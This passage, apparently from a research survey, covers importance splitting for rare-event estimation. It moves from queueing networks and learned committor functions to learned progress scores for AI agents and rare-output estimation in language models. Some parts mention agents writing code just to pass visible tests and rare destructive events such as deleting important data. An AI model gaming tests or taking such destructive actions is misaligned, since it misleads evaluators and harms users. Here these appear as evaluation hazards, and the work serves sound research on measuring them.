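The estimated score beat the naive one every time. It came within a factor of 2.5 of the exact score for the shortest target but was 5 to 33 times worse for the longer ones, probably because the ranking has to be right over a longer path.

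With three queues, the exact function was too hard to calculate. For targets of 10, 15 and 20 customers, the estimated score was 8, 82 and about 370 times as efficient as the naive one, although the last figure depends on an unreliable naive estimate. The larger number of states also made the estimates of $q$ noisier. The score could therefore jump erratically from one state to the next, so Garvels and colleagues had to smooth it.

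The method requires the long-run distribution $\pi$, which is available for some queueing networks, but nobody can run an AI agent backwards from a finished program in this way.

### Counting the steps that remain

Some systems have a formal model that specifies every state and every possible step. *Rare Event Simulation with Fully Automated Importance Splitting* (Budde, D'Argenio and Hermanns, 2015) searches such a model backwards from the event. The search labels states one step from the event with 1, states two steps away with 2, and so on until it reaches the starting state. A state's score is the starting state's label minus its own.

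For two queues in series, this search finds the same score, based on arrivals and transfers, that L'Ecuyer and colleagues wrote by hand. Suppose the second queue holds 8 of the 12 customers needed. If five customers are waiting in the first queue, four transfers are enough, so the distance is four. If the first queue is empty, four arrivals are also needed, so the distance is eight.

In one of their tests, the probability of reaching 12 customers was about $1.9\times10^{-8}$. Plain simulation took about 6,500 seconds to reach the required precision. Splitting took 170 to 210 seconds with the automatic score, depending on the number of copies per level, and 190 to 440 seconds with the length of the second queue as the score. With a third score, the length of the first queue plus twice that of the second, it took 1,600 to 6,800 seconds. The third score ranks states like the automatic score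 while the first queue is short, but it keeps rising with that queue even after it holds enough customers for the overflow. Customers in this test arrived faster than the first server could handle them, so the third score probably gave too much weight to growth in the first queue that would happen anyway. For a target of 14 customers, splitting took about equally long with the automatic score and the length of the second queue.

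The largest reported gain is harder to interpret. In a network where two queues share a server, splitting with the automatic score was about 90 to 150 times as fast as splitting with the hand-written score, the length of the target queue (the one that has to overflow). The latter was slightly slower than plain simulation. But a customer can always join the target queue, so the fewest steps to overflow should equal the number of customers still needed, and the two scores should rank all states identically. The difference in speed may therefore come from where the tool put the levels.

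A step count ignores how likely each step is, and it takes only a few values if most states are a few steps apart. Budde and colleagues mention a densely connected model on which the whole procedure took much longer than plain simulation, mostly because of the search.

A plain step count also leaves out the timers that the finer score in *Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* includes. In 30 minutes, that score at its best gave a margin of error of $1.4\times10^{-7}$, compared with $7.0\times10^{-7}$ for the step count. Reducing a margin fivefold by adding runs would take 25 times as much computing. The step count did no better than plain simulation, whose expected margin for the same time is about $6\times10^{-7}$. The test system was designed to show this effect, so the gain will usually be smaller.

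Timers cause a further problem because a simulator normally draws a timer's whole duration when the timer starts, so a saved state already fixes part of the future for all its copies. Dengler, Budde and Carnevali (2026), in *A Taxonomy of Distance Metrics for Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting*, redraw the remaining durations, given the time already elapsed. In their small example, a system breaks down if mains power fails while the backup unit is out of order. With the backup due to fail at time 9.9, the breakdown is four steps away if the mains are due to fail at 19.9, but 14 steps away if they are due to fail at 18.4. With redrawing, the distance is four in both cases, because the time of the mains failure is not yet fixed.

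The score with redrawing contains less information, but it can give more precise estimates because more runs can reach the higher levels. In tests on three models, redrawing helped most in the largest one and mattered little in a queueing network, where it was more useful to stop runs that could no longer succeed in the remaining time.

### Learning from recorded runs

Without a formal model, recorded runs can take its place. Lucente, Rolland and colleagues (2021), in *Coupling rare event algorithms with data-based learned committor functions*, find the 150 nearest neighbours of each recorded state. They assume that the system could move next to any of the states $y_1,\dots,y_{150}$ that followed those neighbours, with equal probability. The estimate of $q$ then solves

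$$\hat q(x)=\frac{1}{150}\sum_{j=1}^{150}\hat q(y_j),$$

with the same fixed values for the event and for failure as in the equation for regions.

A simpler method labels each recorded state 1 or 0, according to whether the run went on to reach the event, and averages the labels of nearby states. The equation makes better use of the data because it can join the beginning of one run to the end of another. Its squared error was two to three times smaller than the simpler method's on the landscape with two routes, once the recording contained at least four crossings. In a simple six-variable model of the atmosphere, it was roughly ten times smaller after about five crossings.

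Lucente and colleagues then used the learned function as the score in adaptive splitting. The table compares standard errors on the landscape with the lowest possible value, and converts them into the number of runs needed for equal precision:

| Score | Standard error relative to ideal | Runs relative to ideal |
|---|---|---|
| Learned from 2 crossings | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| Learned from 8 or more crossings | about 1.1 | 1.2 |
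| Learned from 21 crossings, main experiment | 1.12 | 1.25 |
| Distance from the left well | 1.25 | 1.6 |
| Horizontal position | 1.4 | 2.0 |

A rough estimate of $q$ from eight crossings was thus nearly as good as the exact function. With six or fewer crossings, the learned scores varied greatly in quality between recordings, and some were worse than the hand-written ones. In the atmosphere model, a score learned from 38 crossings had about 1.2 times the ideal standard error.

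The gains are modest because the experiment used a temperature at which crossings were fairly common. A learned score would help much more at low temperatures, where the horizontal position performs badly, but a plain recording at those temperatures would contain no crossings to learn from.

Lucente and colleagues score a new state by averaging the values of the ten nearest recorded states, giving closer ones more weight. With equal weights, all states with the same ten neighbours would get the same score, and adaptive splitting would have to discard more runs at once.

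### Training a neural network

When a state has too many variables for a search among neighbours, a neural network can estimate $q$ instead. Training adjusts the network so that its output $f(x)$ minimises a loss, and the loss determines what data the experimenter needs.

The most direct loss uses the outcomes of runs. If a run passed through state $x_i$, let $Y_i$ be 1 if it later succeeded and 0 if it failed. The negative log-likelihood is

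$$-\sum_i\big[Y_i\ln f(x_i)+(1-Y_i)\ln(1-f(x_i))\big],$$

and its average is lowest when $f=q$. The squared error $\sum_i(f(x_i)-Y_i)^2$ has the same minimum, but it hardly registers mistakes about small probabilities. Take two equally common states with $q$ = 0.001 and $q$ = 0.00001, and a network that swaps them. The swap raises the expected squared error by 0.2% and the expected log-likelihood loss by 57%. Lucente and colleagues propose the mean squared error, known as the Brier score, for judging a fit, because it can be computed without knowing $q$. For rare events, it is a weak test of the ranking.

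Other losses use the fact that $q(x)$ is the average of $q$ over the next step, so not every run has to be simulated to its end. One penalises the squared difference between $f(x)$ and the average of $f$ over the states that follow. Pigeon and colleagues explain that a single continuation from each state is not enough, because the squared difference then also includes the random variation of $f$ between steps. Training can reduce this variation by making $f$ too flat. Multiplying the differences from two independent continuations avoids this. Splitting can supply these continuations, since it restarts several copies from the same state. The training states can come from any distribution that covers the relevant part of the system.

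A variational loss needs only one continuation. It minimises the average of

$$\big(f(x_{t+1})-f(x_t)\big)^2$$

along a long recorded run, with $f$ fixed at 1 in the event and 0 in the starting region, where a failed attempt ends. But this gives $q$ only if the system behaves statistically the same forwards and backwards in time, and if the states appear with their long-run frequencies. Data from splitting contain too many states close to the event, so they would need weights. An agent's run also violates the first condition, because the agent can't regain the budget it has spent.

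Pigeon and colleagues describe losses that compare the logarithms of very small probabilities, so that a tenfold error counts the same at 0.0001 as at 0.01. Their own loss can also fit the logarithm of $q$ along simulated runs.

### The loop between fitting and splitting

A better score produces more successes, which allow a better fit. The experimenter can therefore start with a crude score, fit $q$ to the resulting runs, use the fit as the score for the next splitting experiment, and repeat. Pigeon and colleagues couple their network to adaptive splitting in this way, and need to know only the starting region and the event at the start. Lucente and colleagues propose the same loop but ran only one pass, so their results don't show whether further passes would help.

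Splitting leaves the dynamics unchanged, so the outcome of each restart is valid evidence about $q$ in the state where it began. But the training data must include the discarded runs. When adaptive splitting ends normally, all the remaining runs have succeeded, and a network trained only on these would predict certain success from every state. In fixed effort, a restart that reaches the next level stops there, before its final outcome is known, so its label can be the current estimate of $q$ in the state where it stopped. A restart that fails first can be labelled 0.

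The loop can also reinforce errors. If the first score undervalues a route, splitting produces few runs there, and the next fit has little data about it. On the two-route landscape, a recording with one crossing was not enough to show the structure of $q$, while a recording with two crossings happened to contain both routes. Adding runs from experiments with different kinds of scores makes it less likely that every round misses the same route.

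### Errors in ranking and errors in calibration

Adaptive splitting uses only the order of the scores, so errors that leave the order unchanged don't affect it. Calibration matters more if the experimenter sets the levels beforehand at particular values of $q$, but a few pilot runs can then correct the levels.

If the errors differ between kinds of states, they can change the ranking. The costliest mistake is to put a dead end above a route that can still succeed. Suppose that 9% of runs enter a dead end, while 1% find a live route with three steps left, each with probability 0.1. $P$ is then one in 100,000. Consider adaptive splitting with 1,000 runs in play:

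- If the dead end ranks below the live route, copies on the live route soon replace the runs in the dead end. The relative error is a little under 40%.
- If the dead end ranks above every unfinished state on the live route, the algorithm discards the live runs first. About 90% of experiments return zero, and the others average roughly ten times the true value.

By contrast, swapping two dead ends costs nothing, and swapping two states with similar chances costs little.

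Random errors are a particular problem because adaptive splitting rates each run by its highest score. If the errors of 100 successive scores are independent, the largest is on average 2.5 standard deviations above zero. Long runs will then tend to rank too high because they have had more chances to get a lucky score.

The number of levels also matters, because ranking errors at each level could add to the variance. In the queue experiments, the probabilities were between $10^{-24}$ and $10^{-52}$, so runs had to pass dozens of levels. This may be why the estimated scores fell much further short of the exact function there than on Lucente and colleagues' landscape.

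### Freezing the score before the final estimate

Refitting the importance function to the runs in progress can bias the estimate from adaptive splitting, because the choice of level then depends on what those runs did after passing it.

An extreme case shows how large the bias can be. Suppose $P$ is 0.01 and one of 100 runs succeeds. A network memorises these runs and scores every state of the successful run, from its first turn on, above every state of the other runs. If adaptive splitting continues with the same 100 runs, only the successful one passes the first level, so the first factor is 1/100. Splitting replaces the other 99 with copies that restart from the first turn of the successful run, where the chance of success may still be about 1%. About one of these copies succeeds. Together with the original run, that makes the final factor 2/100 and the estimate 0.0002, which is fifty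 times too low. If splitting started with new runs instead, the memorised score would still be poor, but the estimate would be unbiased.

The experimenter should therefore train on pilot runs, fix the network's parameters, and begin the final experiment with new runs from the start of the task. Each earlier round of the loop also gives an unbiased estimate if it began with new runs and used a score fitted only to previous rounds. These estimates can be averaged into the result without bias if the weights are chosen in advance. Reporting only the round with the narrowest confidence interval is not safe, because a round that missed the main route can have a very narrow interval.

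## Learned progress scores for AI agents

Milestones give an evaluator only a few levels and cannot distinguish good work from bad among runs that have reached the same milestone. A model that rates unfinished runs could provide a finer score, and developers already use such models to train agents and to stop hopeless runs early. In published tests, the ratings separate successes from failures fairly well once a run is over, but much less well during its first half. Nobody seems to have used such a model as an importance function. A search of arXiv for papers since June 2025 found no experiment that splits agent runs on a learned score.

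### What each kind of model predicts

The closest match to the success probability $q$ is a value function, which reinforcement learning uses to estimate the reward an agent can expect from its current state. *AgentPRM* (2025) defines two versions for language-model agents. If success earns 1 and failure earns 0, $V(s)$ is the chance of success from state $s$, and $Q(s,a)$ is the chance after the agent takes action $a$ there. Training minimises the squared difference between the model's output and an estimate of $Q$ from simulated runs. $V$ equals $q$ only if those runs come from the agent under evaluation and the state includes everything that affects the outcome, such as the files and remaining budget as well as the conversation.

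A value function is one kind of process reward model. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) contrasts these models, which evaluate the steps of a run, with outcome reward models, which judge only the final answer. *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL* (2026) sorts process reward models by their training data. Some learn from grades that people or AI systems give to each step. These models predict the grades, but a run can consist entirely of correct steps and still fail by running out of time. Others learn from the outcomes of whole runs and derive a score for each step from the trained model's log probabilities.

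*Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) avoids training a reward model by comparing an agent trained with reinforcement learning with its reference model. The comparison gives an estimate of the advantage, $Q(s,a)-V(s)$, which is how much an action changes the expected reward. An importance function has to rank states rather than measure changes between them. Adding up the advantages along a run gives the total change in $V$ except for the part due to luck outside the agent's control, such as an unusually helpful search result, so the sum would underrate a run that had such luck.

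A language model asked to judge progress has no specific training target, so its answer depends on the prompt and its general training. It may rate how good the work looks or how close a competent engineer would be to finishing, whereas $q$ depends on what this particular agent will do with its remaining budget.

Sequential Monte Carlo can also use a learned score, called a twist function $\psi$. When a run moves from state $x$ to $y$, the method weights it by $\psi(y)/\psi(x)$, then resamples runs in proportion to their weights. For an event that either happens or doesn't, the best $\psi$ is proportional to $q$. Both the values of $\psi$ and the order in which it ranks states matter, as in splitting without levels. Yang, Mittal and colleagues point out in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) that the usual contrastive training relies on examples of the event, which are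 hard to obtain when the event is rare.

### How well the scores rank unfinished runs

Researchers usually evaluate how a score ranks runs by its AUROC, the chance that it puts a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. An uninformative score gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. Many published values are between 0.85 and 0.94, but they are calculated on runs pooled from many tasks, so a score can do well just by recognising which tasks are easy. That ability is useless for splitting, where every run attempts the same task.

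*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) measures how much of the ranking remains within a task. It uses benchmarks where the same agent attempted each task several times, and compares successes with failures only when the task and the agent's model are the same. A score based only on how often the model had failed the task reached 0.945 on the pooled runs and exactly 0.5 within tasks.

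Scores based on the run itself did only slightly better than chance in the early turns. The researchers trained classifiers on message lengths, error messages, repetition, tool use and the text of the run. For 80,000 coding runs by three Llama 3 models, their within-task AUROC was 0.52 after two turns, 0.54 after five, 0.60 after ten and 0.65 after twenty. For 67,000 runs by a stronger model, Qwen3-Coder-480B, it stayed between 0.49 and 0.50 for the first twenty turns. Classifiers trained on two other models' internal activations averaged about 0.51 over the first ten turns.

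The results were better for weak agents. Among 17 models on one benchmark, the AUROC was 0.83 for the weakest and below 0.5 for the two strongest. This is mildly encouraging for splitting, since an agent that almost never completes a task is weak relative to that task. But the comparison included only tasks on which the model had both succeeded and failed in a few attempts, so it provides little evidence about very rare successes.

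An agent's own confidence is no better early in a run. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked five models to state their confidence from 0 to 100 at every step of long research tasks. The average AUROC was at most 0.60 halfway through a run, still below 0.70 at 90% and 0.85 at the end. These figures may be too high, because they come from comparing runs across tasks and measuring progress as a fraction of each run's final length. That length is unknown while a run is in progress, and Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found that using it raised one score's AUROC from 0.57 to 0.63.

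The most accurate scores come from *Divergent Paths* (Gill, Gogia and Guzmán, 2026). Its model, Precog-RM, compares a run's actions and the responses to them with a few labelled runs of the same task. On finished runs, it reached an AUROC of 0.78 to 0.95 within tasks, depending on the benchmark and the agent. Another version, trained on unfinished runs, stopped a run when it was at least 90% confident of the outcome. It stopped 45% of runs on a customer-service benchmark and correctly predicted the outcome of 84% of them. On a function-calling benchmark, it stopped 37% and was correct for 90%. This saved 20% and 16% of all steps, respectively, so if the stopped runs were of average length, it stopped them a little more than halfway through. On a medical benchmark, its early predictions were close to chance.

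A rough calculation shows what such values mean for splitting. Suppose success is rare, the scores of eventual successes and failures follow normal distributions with the same spread, and the experimenter keeps the top tenth of runs at some moment:

| AUROC | Where researchers measured it | Share of eventual successes in the top tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | Qwen3-Coder-480B, first twenty turns | 10% |
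| 0.60 | Llama 3 models, after ten turns | 18% |
| 0.65 | Llama 3 models, after twenty turns | 23% |
| 0.85 | Stated confidence, finished runs | 57% |
| 0.95 | Precog-RM at its best, finished runs | 85% |

With an AUROC of 0.60, the selected runs are 1.8 times as likely to succeed as the average run. They would be ten times as likely if the separation were perfect.

Even a good score can have a low AUROC if luck later in the run decides most outcomes. Suppose half the runs have a 40% chance of success at this point and the other half have a 60% chance. The exact $q$ then has an AUROC of only 0.60. If every run had the same chance, the exact $q$ would have an AUROC of 0.50, and copying any of the runs would be equally good. Recorded runs alone are not enough to distinguish a bad score from an outcome that is still open, which requires restarting from the same state several times.

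### Learning the score is itself a rare-event problem

Yang and colleagues make the strongest case against learned scores. They consider a language model that produces one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and an event that either happens or doesn't, such as an agent issuing a combination of commands that deletes important data. The event itself gives no intermediate values: every run scores zero until it happens. The natural alternative is to score an unfinished output $y$ by $q(y)$, the ideal importance function, which satisfies

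$$q(y)=\sum_u p(u\mid y)\,q(yu),$$

where $u$ runs over all possible next tokens and $yu$ is the output with $u$ added. Computing it exactly means summing over every possible continuation. The small model GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so there are about $10^{47}$ possible outputs of only ten tokens. Before the first token, $q$ is simply $P$.

The remaining option is to learn the score from recorded runs, but only about one ordinary run in $1/P$ contains the event. If $P$ is one in a million, collecting eight runs that contain the event takes about eight million ordinary runs. Simple counting over those eight million runs would also give an estimate of $P$, with a relative error of about 35%. An ideal splitting experiment with nine levels needs only 29,500 runs for a relative error of 10%.

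Part of this objection does not apply to splitting. Yang and colleagues require a learned score both to guide the search and to define the event exactly. In splitting, a separate check decides whether the task is complete, so the score only has to order the unfinished states. The rest of the objection has three main replies.

Process reward models often overestimate the chance of success, as *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) found for mathematical reasoning, and *Distributional Process Reward Models* (2026) tries to correct this. Adaptive splitting uses only the ranking of states, so overestimates that left the order unchanged would not affect it. Researchers have tested this idea on queues and physical systems, where rough estimates of $q$ sometimes came close to the exact function. For agents, the only evidence is the AUROC results, which are weak for early turns. Relying on the ranking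 also doesn't solve the shortage of data, because a model trained without any runs that got past the halfway point has little basis for ranking the states beyond it.

**Runs that pass intermediate levels provide data for fitting a progress score.** Suppose an event with probability one in a million has six levels, each with conditional probability 0.1. With 200 runs per level, about 20 runs pass each one, so 1,200 runs provide about 120 examples of progress. Plain repetition would need about 120 million runs to provide 120 successes. An evaluator could therefore start with milestones as levels, then alternate between fitting a score and using it for splitting. This method has worked on simulated physical systems, but nobody seems to have reported it for agents. It also requires a task that the evaluator can restart from intermediate states. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* notes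 that agents take irreversible actions, such as sending an email, which prevent repeated runs from the same state. Running the whole task inside a virtual machine avoids this problem unless the agent uses a live outside service.

**Easier tasks and stronger agents can provide successes.** Gill and colleagues tested part of this idea. On tasks Precog-RM had not seen, its average AUROC for finished runs was 0.80 when it was trained on runs from one other agent and 0.84 with two. Including runs by the agent under evaluation raised it to about 0.86. On benchmarks it had not seen, it did no better than an untrained version of the model. Even on a benchmark it has seen, it needs at least one success on the new task for comparison, and getting one takes about $1/P$ runs unless a stronger agent provides it.

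In a further experiment, Gill and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on customer-service tasks, using runs by a much larger, stronger model as the examples of success and failure. Stopping runs early on the basis of these examples saved 47% of the training computation. The trained model solved 32% of test tasks, compared with 35% when every run continued to the end. The larger model's runs were therefore informative, but Qwen3-8B already solved about a fifth of the test tasks before training. Nobody has tested the idea on tasks that the weaker agent completes once in thousands of attempts.

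A score trained on a stronger agent can also rank states in the wrong order for a weaker one. Suppose a strong agent finishes 70% of programs with an ambitious design and 50% of those with a simple one, while a weak agent finishes 0.01% and 2%. Splitting with a score trained on the strong agent would put most of the weak agent's copies into ambitious programs, which it almost never finishes. Most experiments would then underestimate the weak agent's success rate.

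Yang and colleagues show that a useful guide does not always require examples of the event. Their method, Iterative Unalignment, trains a copy of the model to produce the event more often, then corrects for the change by importance sampling. The guide is a formula based on the model's token probabilities. For events with probabilities between $10^{-8}$ and $10^{-7}$ in outputs of 50 tokens, about 1,100 samples from the trained copy were enough to bring 95% of estimates within a factor of ten of the true value, while plain sampling would need 92 million. Even with training included, the method was about 950 times as efficient. But each event was the appearance of a particular token, for which such a formula is easy to write. For an agent's task, the evaluator must first find out what tends to lead to success.

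They recommend a guide that favours every way the event can happen, even if it also favours many outputs without the event. For instance, deleting data requires a destructive command, so a guide can favour that command even though the agent sometimes lacks the permissions to carry it out. This advice only partly applies to splitting, where trajectories that don't lead to the event can displace those that do if they score higher.

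### Rare-event experiments on language models

The most closely related experiments all use simple, hand-written scores, and none involves an agent carrying out a task. Three of them estimate the probabilities of rare events by splitting, resampling or otherwise favouring outputs with high scores.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* applies adaptive splitting to transformers with one, two and four layers. The input is random, and the event is that a given token becomes the model's top choice for the next token. The score is that token's logit (the model's output for a token before conversion to a probability) minus the highest logit of any other token. The test covered 256 tokens with true probabilities between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$, on eight kinds of input.

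The method copies and alters the model's internal activations, not its input text. This avoids the difficulty of changing text in small steps, but the altered activations come from a fitted statistical distribution and need not correspond to any real input, so the proof that splitting is unbiased doesn't apply. With a loss function that penalized overestimates and underestimates about equally, splitting beat the best competing method on two of the three models and tied on the third. The competing method did better when the loss function penalized underestimates much more heavily, because it tended to overestimate. Methods that searched for suitable input texts often gave estimates of zero for the rarest tokens.

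*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) studies 100-token continuations by TinyStories-8M, a small model trained on children's stories. It scores each text in two ways, by its probability and by an index of how hard it is to read. The method cuts a continuation at a random point, generates a new ending, and accepts or rejects the result according to the score. With about the same number of generated tokens as plain sampling, it could estimate the probabilities of events that were orders of magnitude rarer. Some estimates for the rarest events still changed by nearly 100% when the researchers doubled the length of the simulation. The score itself defined the event, so it could not steer the search in the wrong direction. For events without a natural score, the paper suggests building one from expert knowledge or reward models, but does not test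 this.

Yang and colleagues tried the same method on GPT-2, with the appearance of a given token in ten tokens of output as the event. The score was the average log probability of the target token at each step. For each event, the method evaluated 128,000 outputs:

| True probability | Share of sampled outputs with the event | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 6.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.0 × 10⁻³ | 6.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 6.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 7.4 × 10⁻⁶ |
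| 1.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 0 | 0 |
| 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 0 | 0 |
| 1.4 × 10⁻⁸ | 0 | 0 |

They attribute the zeros to the method's small changes to existing outputs, which rarely reach isolated successes. The guidance was also weak, since it made the events in the first two rows only 1.7 and 5.8 times as frequent. Even at 5.8 times the natural frequency, 128,000 outputs would contain, on average, only about one example of the third event and 0.1 of the fourth.

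Their test of twisted sequential Monte Carlo is more relevant to splitting because the method copies unfinished outputs. After each step, it generated 20 two-token continuations, averaged the log probability of the target token along them, and copied the outputs with the best scores. On ten events with probabilities between $10^{-6}$ and $10^{-9}$, the method was on average 0.87 times as efficient as plain sampling. Repeated copying left most outputs with the same few beginnings.

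The choice of score may partly explain this result. Suppose the target token has probabilities $10^{-3}$ and $10^{-9}$ in the next two steps of one output, and $10^{-5}$ in both steps of another. The token is about 50 times as likely to appear in the first output, but the second has the higher average log probability. The event is also hard for splitting, because a single improbable token can complete it without any gradual progress. The result is therefore weak evidence about long agent tasks with real intermediate stages, but it does show that a plausible score computed directly from the model can perform worse than no score.

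### Testing a score by restarting the same states

An evaluator can check a score before relying on it by taking several runs that have just entered the same level, restarting each one many times from its entrance state, and counting how many restarts reach a later goal. If the score satisfies the equal-chance rule, the success rates for the different entrance states should differ only by random variation.

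Let $p(X)$ be the chance that a restart from entrance state $X$ reaches the goal, and let $p$ be its average. The variance of a single restart's outcome then splits into a part between states and a part within them:

$$p(1-p)=\mathrm{Var}\big(p(X)\big)+E\big[p(X)\,(1-p(X))\big].$$

With $A$ states and $R$ restarts from each, let $x_i$ be the success rate from state $i$ and $s^2$ the sample variance of these rates. The estimates of the two parts are

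$$\hat W=\frac{R}{R-1}\cdot\frac1A\sum_{i=1}^{A}x_i(1-x_i),\qquad \hat B=s^2-\frac{\hat W}{R},$$

where $\hat W$ is the variance within states and $\hat B$ the variance between them. The subtraction removes the differences that chance would produce even if all the states were equally good.

Suppose a learned score puts ten coding runs at the same level, and the evaluator restarts each one 20 times from that point. The runs succeed 0, 0, 1, 0, 9, 1, 0, 12, 1 and 0 times, an average rate of 12%. The variance of the ten rates is 0.047, about nine times what we would expect if every state had the same chance of success. The formulas give a within-state variance of $\hat W$ = 0.066 and a between-state variance of $\hat B$ = 0.044, so differences between states account for 40% of the total variance.

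The 200 restarts are therefore only as informative as about 23 independent ones (200 divided by $1+19\times0.40$). The standard error of the average rate is 0.069, three times the value of 0.023 that the binomial formula would give. The result also shows how many copies to make. If a fraction $p_1$ of runs from the start reach the level and all runs cost the same, the best number of copies per entrance state is about

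$$\sqrt{\frac{\hat W}{p_1\left[(1-p_1)\,p^2+\hat B\right]}}.$$

For $p_1$ = 0.1 this is between three and four. It would be nine if the states were equally promising.

The evaluator can use the same data to test a proposed replacement score. Suppose the new score ranks the states with 9 and 12 successes, and one of the states with a single success, above the other seven. The variance between states is 0.044 overall and 0.017 within these two groups, so the new score explains about 60% of the variance. Ten states are too few for a precise figure, and the evaluator should confirm the result on states that were not used to choose the new score.

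The goal must be judged independently of the score. If it is just the next value of the same score, runs that only look good may all reach it at similar rates and never complete the task. Completion is the best goal when enough runs achieve it; otherwise, the best goal is a later milestone that can be checked reliably. When a milestone is used at early levels, the test may miss differences that matter only near the end of the task.

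The restarts also need fresh randomness, which *Sequential Monte Carlo for Network Resilience Assessment and Control* (2026) lists as a requirement for simulators. If the software restores the random seed along with the saved state, all 20 copies may repeat the same run, and differences due to luck will look like errors in the score. If it fails to restore some of the files, real differences between the states may disappear.

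A score can pass the test and still be poor. If one entrance state in a hundred accounts for most of the successes, a sample of ten states misses it 90% of the time, and the other states may look equally unpromising. Sampling more states, with fewer restarts each, makes such exceptions easier to find. An ordinary splitting experiment already restarts entrance states several times, so it provides some of this information without extra computation.

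### Runs that only look successful

Splitting selects for high scores at every level, so a small flaw in the score can have a large effect. Suppose 2% of runs produce work that looks finished but can never pass the final check. A judge that overrates polished work passes these runs at each level with probability 0.9, and the others with probability 0.3. After four levels, these runs make up 62% of the survivors. They don't bias the estimate, because the final check keeps them from counting as successes, but most of the restarts at that level go to runs that can't succeed.

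Dorman and colleagues favoured high values of a readability index that rates text as harder when its words are longer. This led the model to write "Trurururu" and then repeat "ru" dozens of times. The result was valid for an experiment about the index, but someone using the index to find sophisticated prose would have collected nonsense.

A score based on test results and file contents is harder to distort than one based on the agent's account of its work. In experiments by Gill and colleagues, the agent's written reasoning added no useful information to what its actions and the responses to them already contained, so the evaluator can leave it out of the score without much loss, at least on similar tasks. Some tests should also stay hidden from the agent so that it cannot write its program just to pass them.

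### Long plateaus and sudden jumps

On research tasks, a progress score may stay uninformative for most of a run because agents often abandon one line of search for another. Li and colleagues found that on BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard web searches, 87% of runs changed direction at least once, with an average of 8.5 changes per run. The correlation between the agents' confidence and the outcome was below 0.15 before the last change and between 0.3 and 0.5 five steps after it.

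In one successful run, the agent's confidence fell from 70 to 55 over the first four steps, then jumped to 85 when it found the right person's page. In adaptive splitting, this run's score would have stayed at 70 until the jump. A run that started with an overconfident score of 75 would have ranked above it, and the algorithm might have discarded the successful run just before it found the page.

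A score may stay flat while the agent searches because all runs still have the same chance of success. In that case there is nothing to select yet, and the evaluator should let them continue. Alternatively, some runs may have already gathered better evidence that the score doesn't reflect. The evaluator can tell these cases apart with the restart test, by saving several runs with the same score at, say, turn 20 and restarting each of them. If their success rates differ widely, a better score could distinguish between them.

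Jumps can leave a large variance even when the score is exactly $q$. Suppose 5% of runs reach the first level gradually and then have a 0.1% chance of finishing, while one run in 1,000 makes a discovery that takes it past several levels to a point where it has a 50% chance of finishing. $P$ is then 0.00055, and 91% of it comes from the discoveries. A first stage of 200 runs contains no discovery 82% of the time, and the estimates from those experiments average less than a tenth of the true value. Moving the levels doesn't help, because the score doesn't distinguish the lucky runs before they jump. It takes about 3,000 runs from the start to have a 95% chance of at least one discovery.

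Once the evaluator has such a run, they can check whether the jump was as sudden as it looked by restarting the run 20 times from each of several earlier turns. The results show roughly when the chance of success rose. If it rose before the discovery, for example when the agent opened a particular document, the evaluator can use a new score that rewards that step and place a level there in later experiments. If it rose only at the discovery, the evaluator needs more runs from the start.
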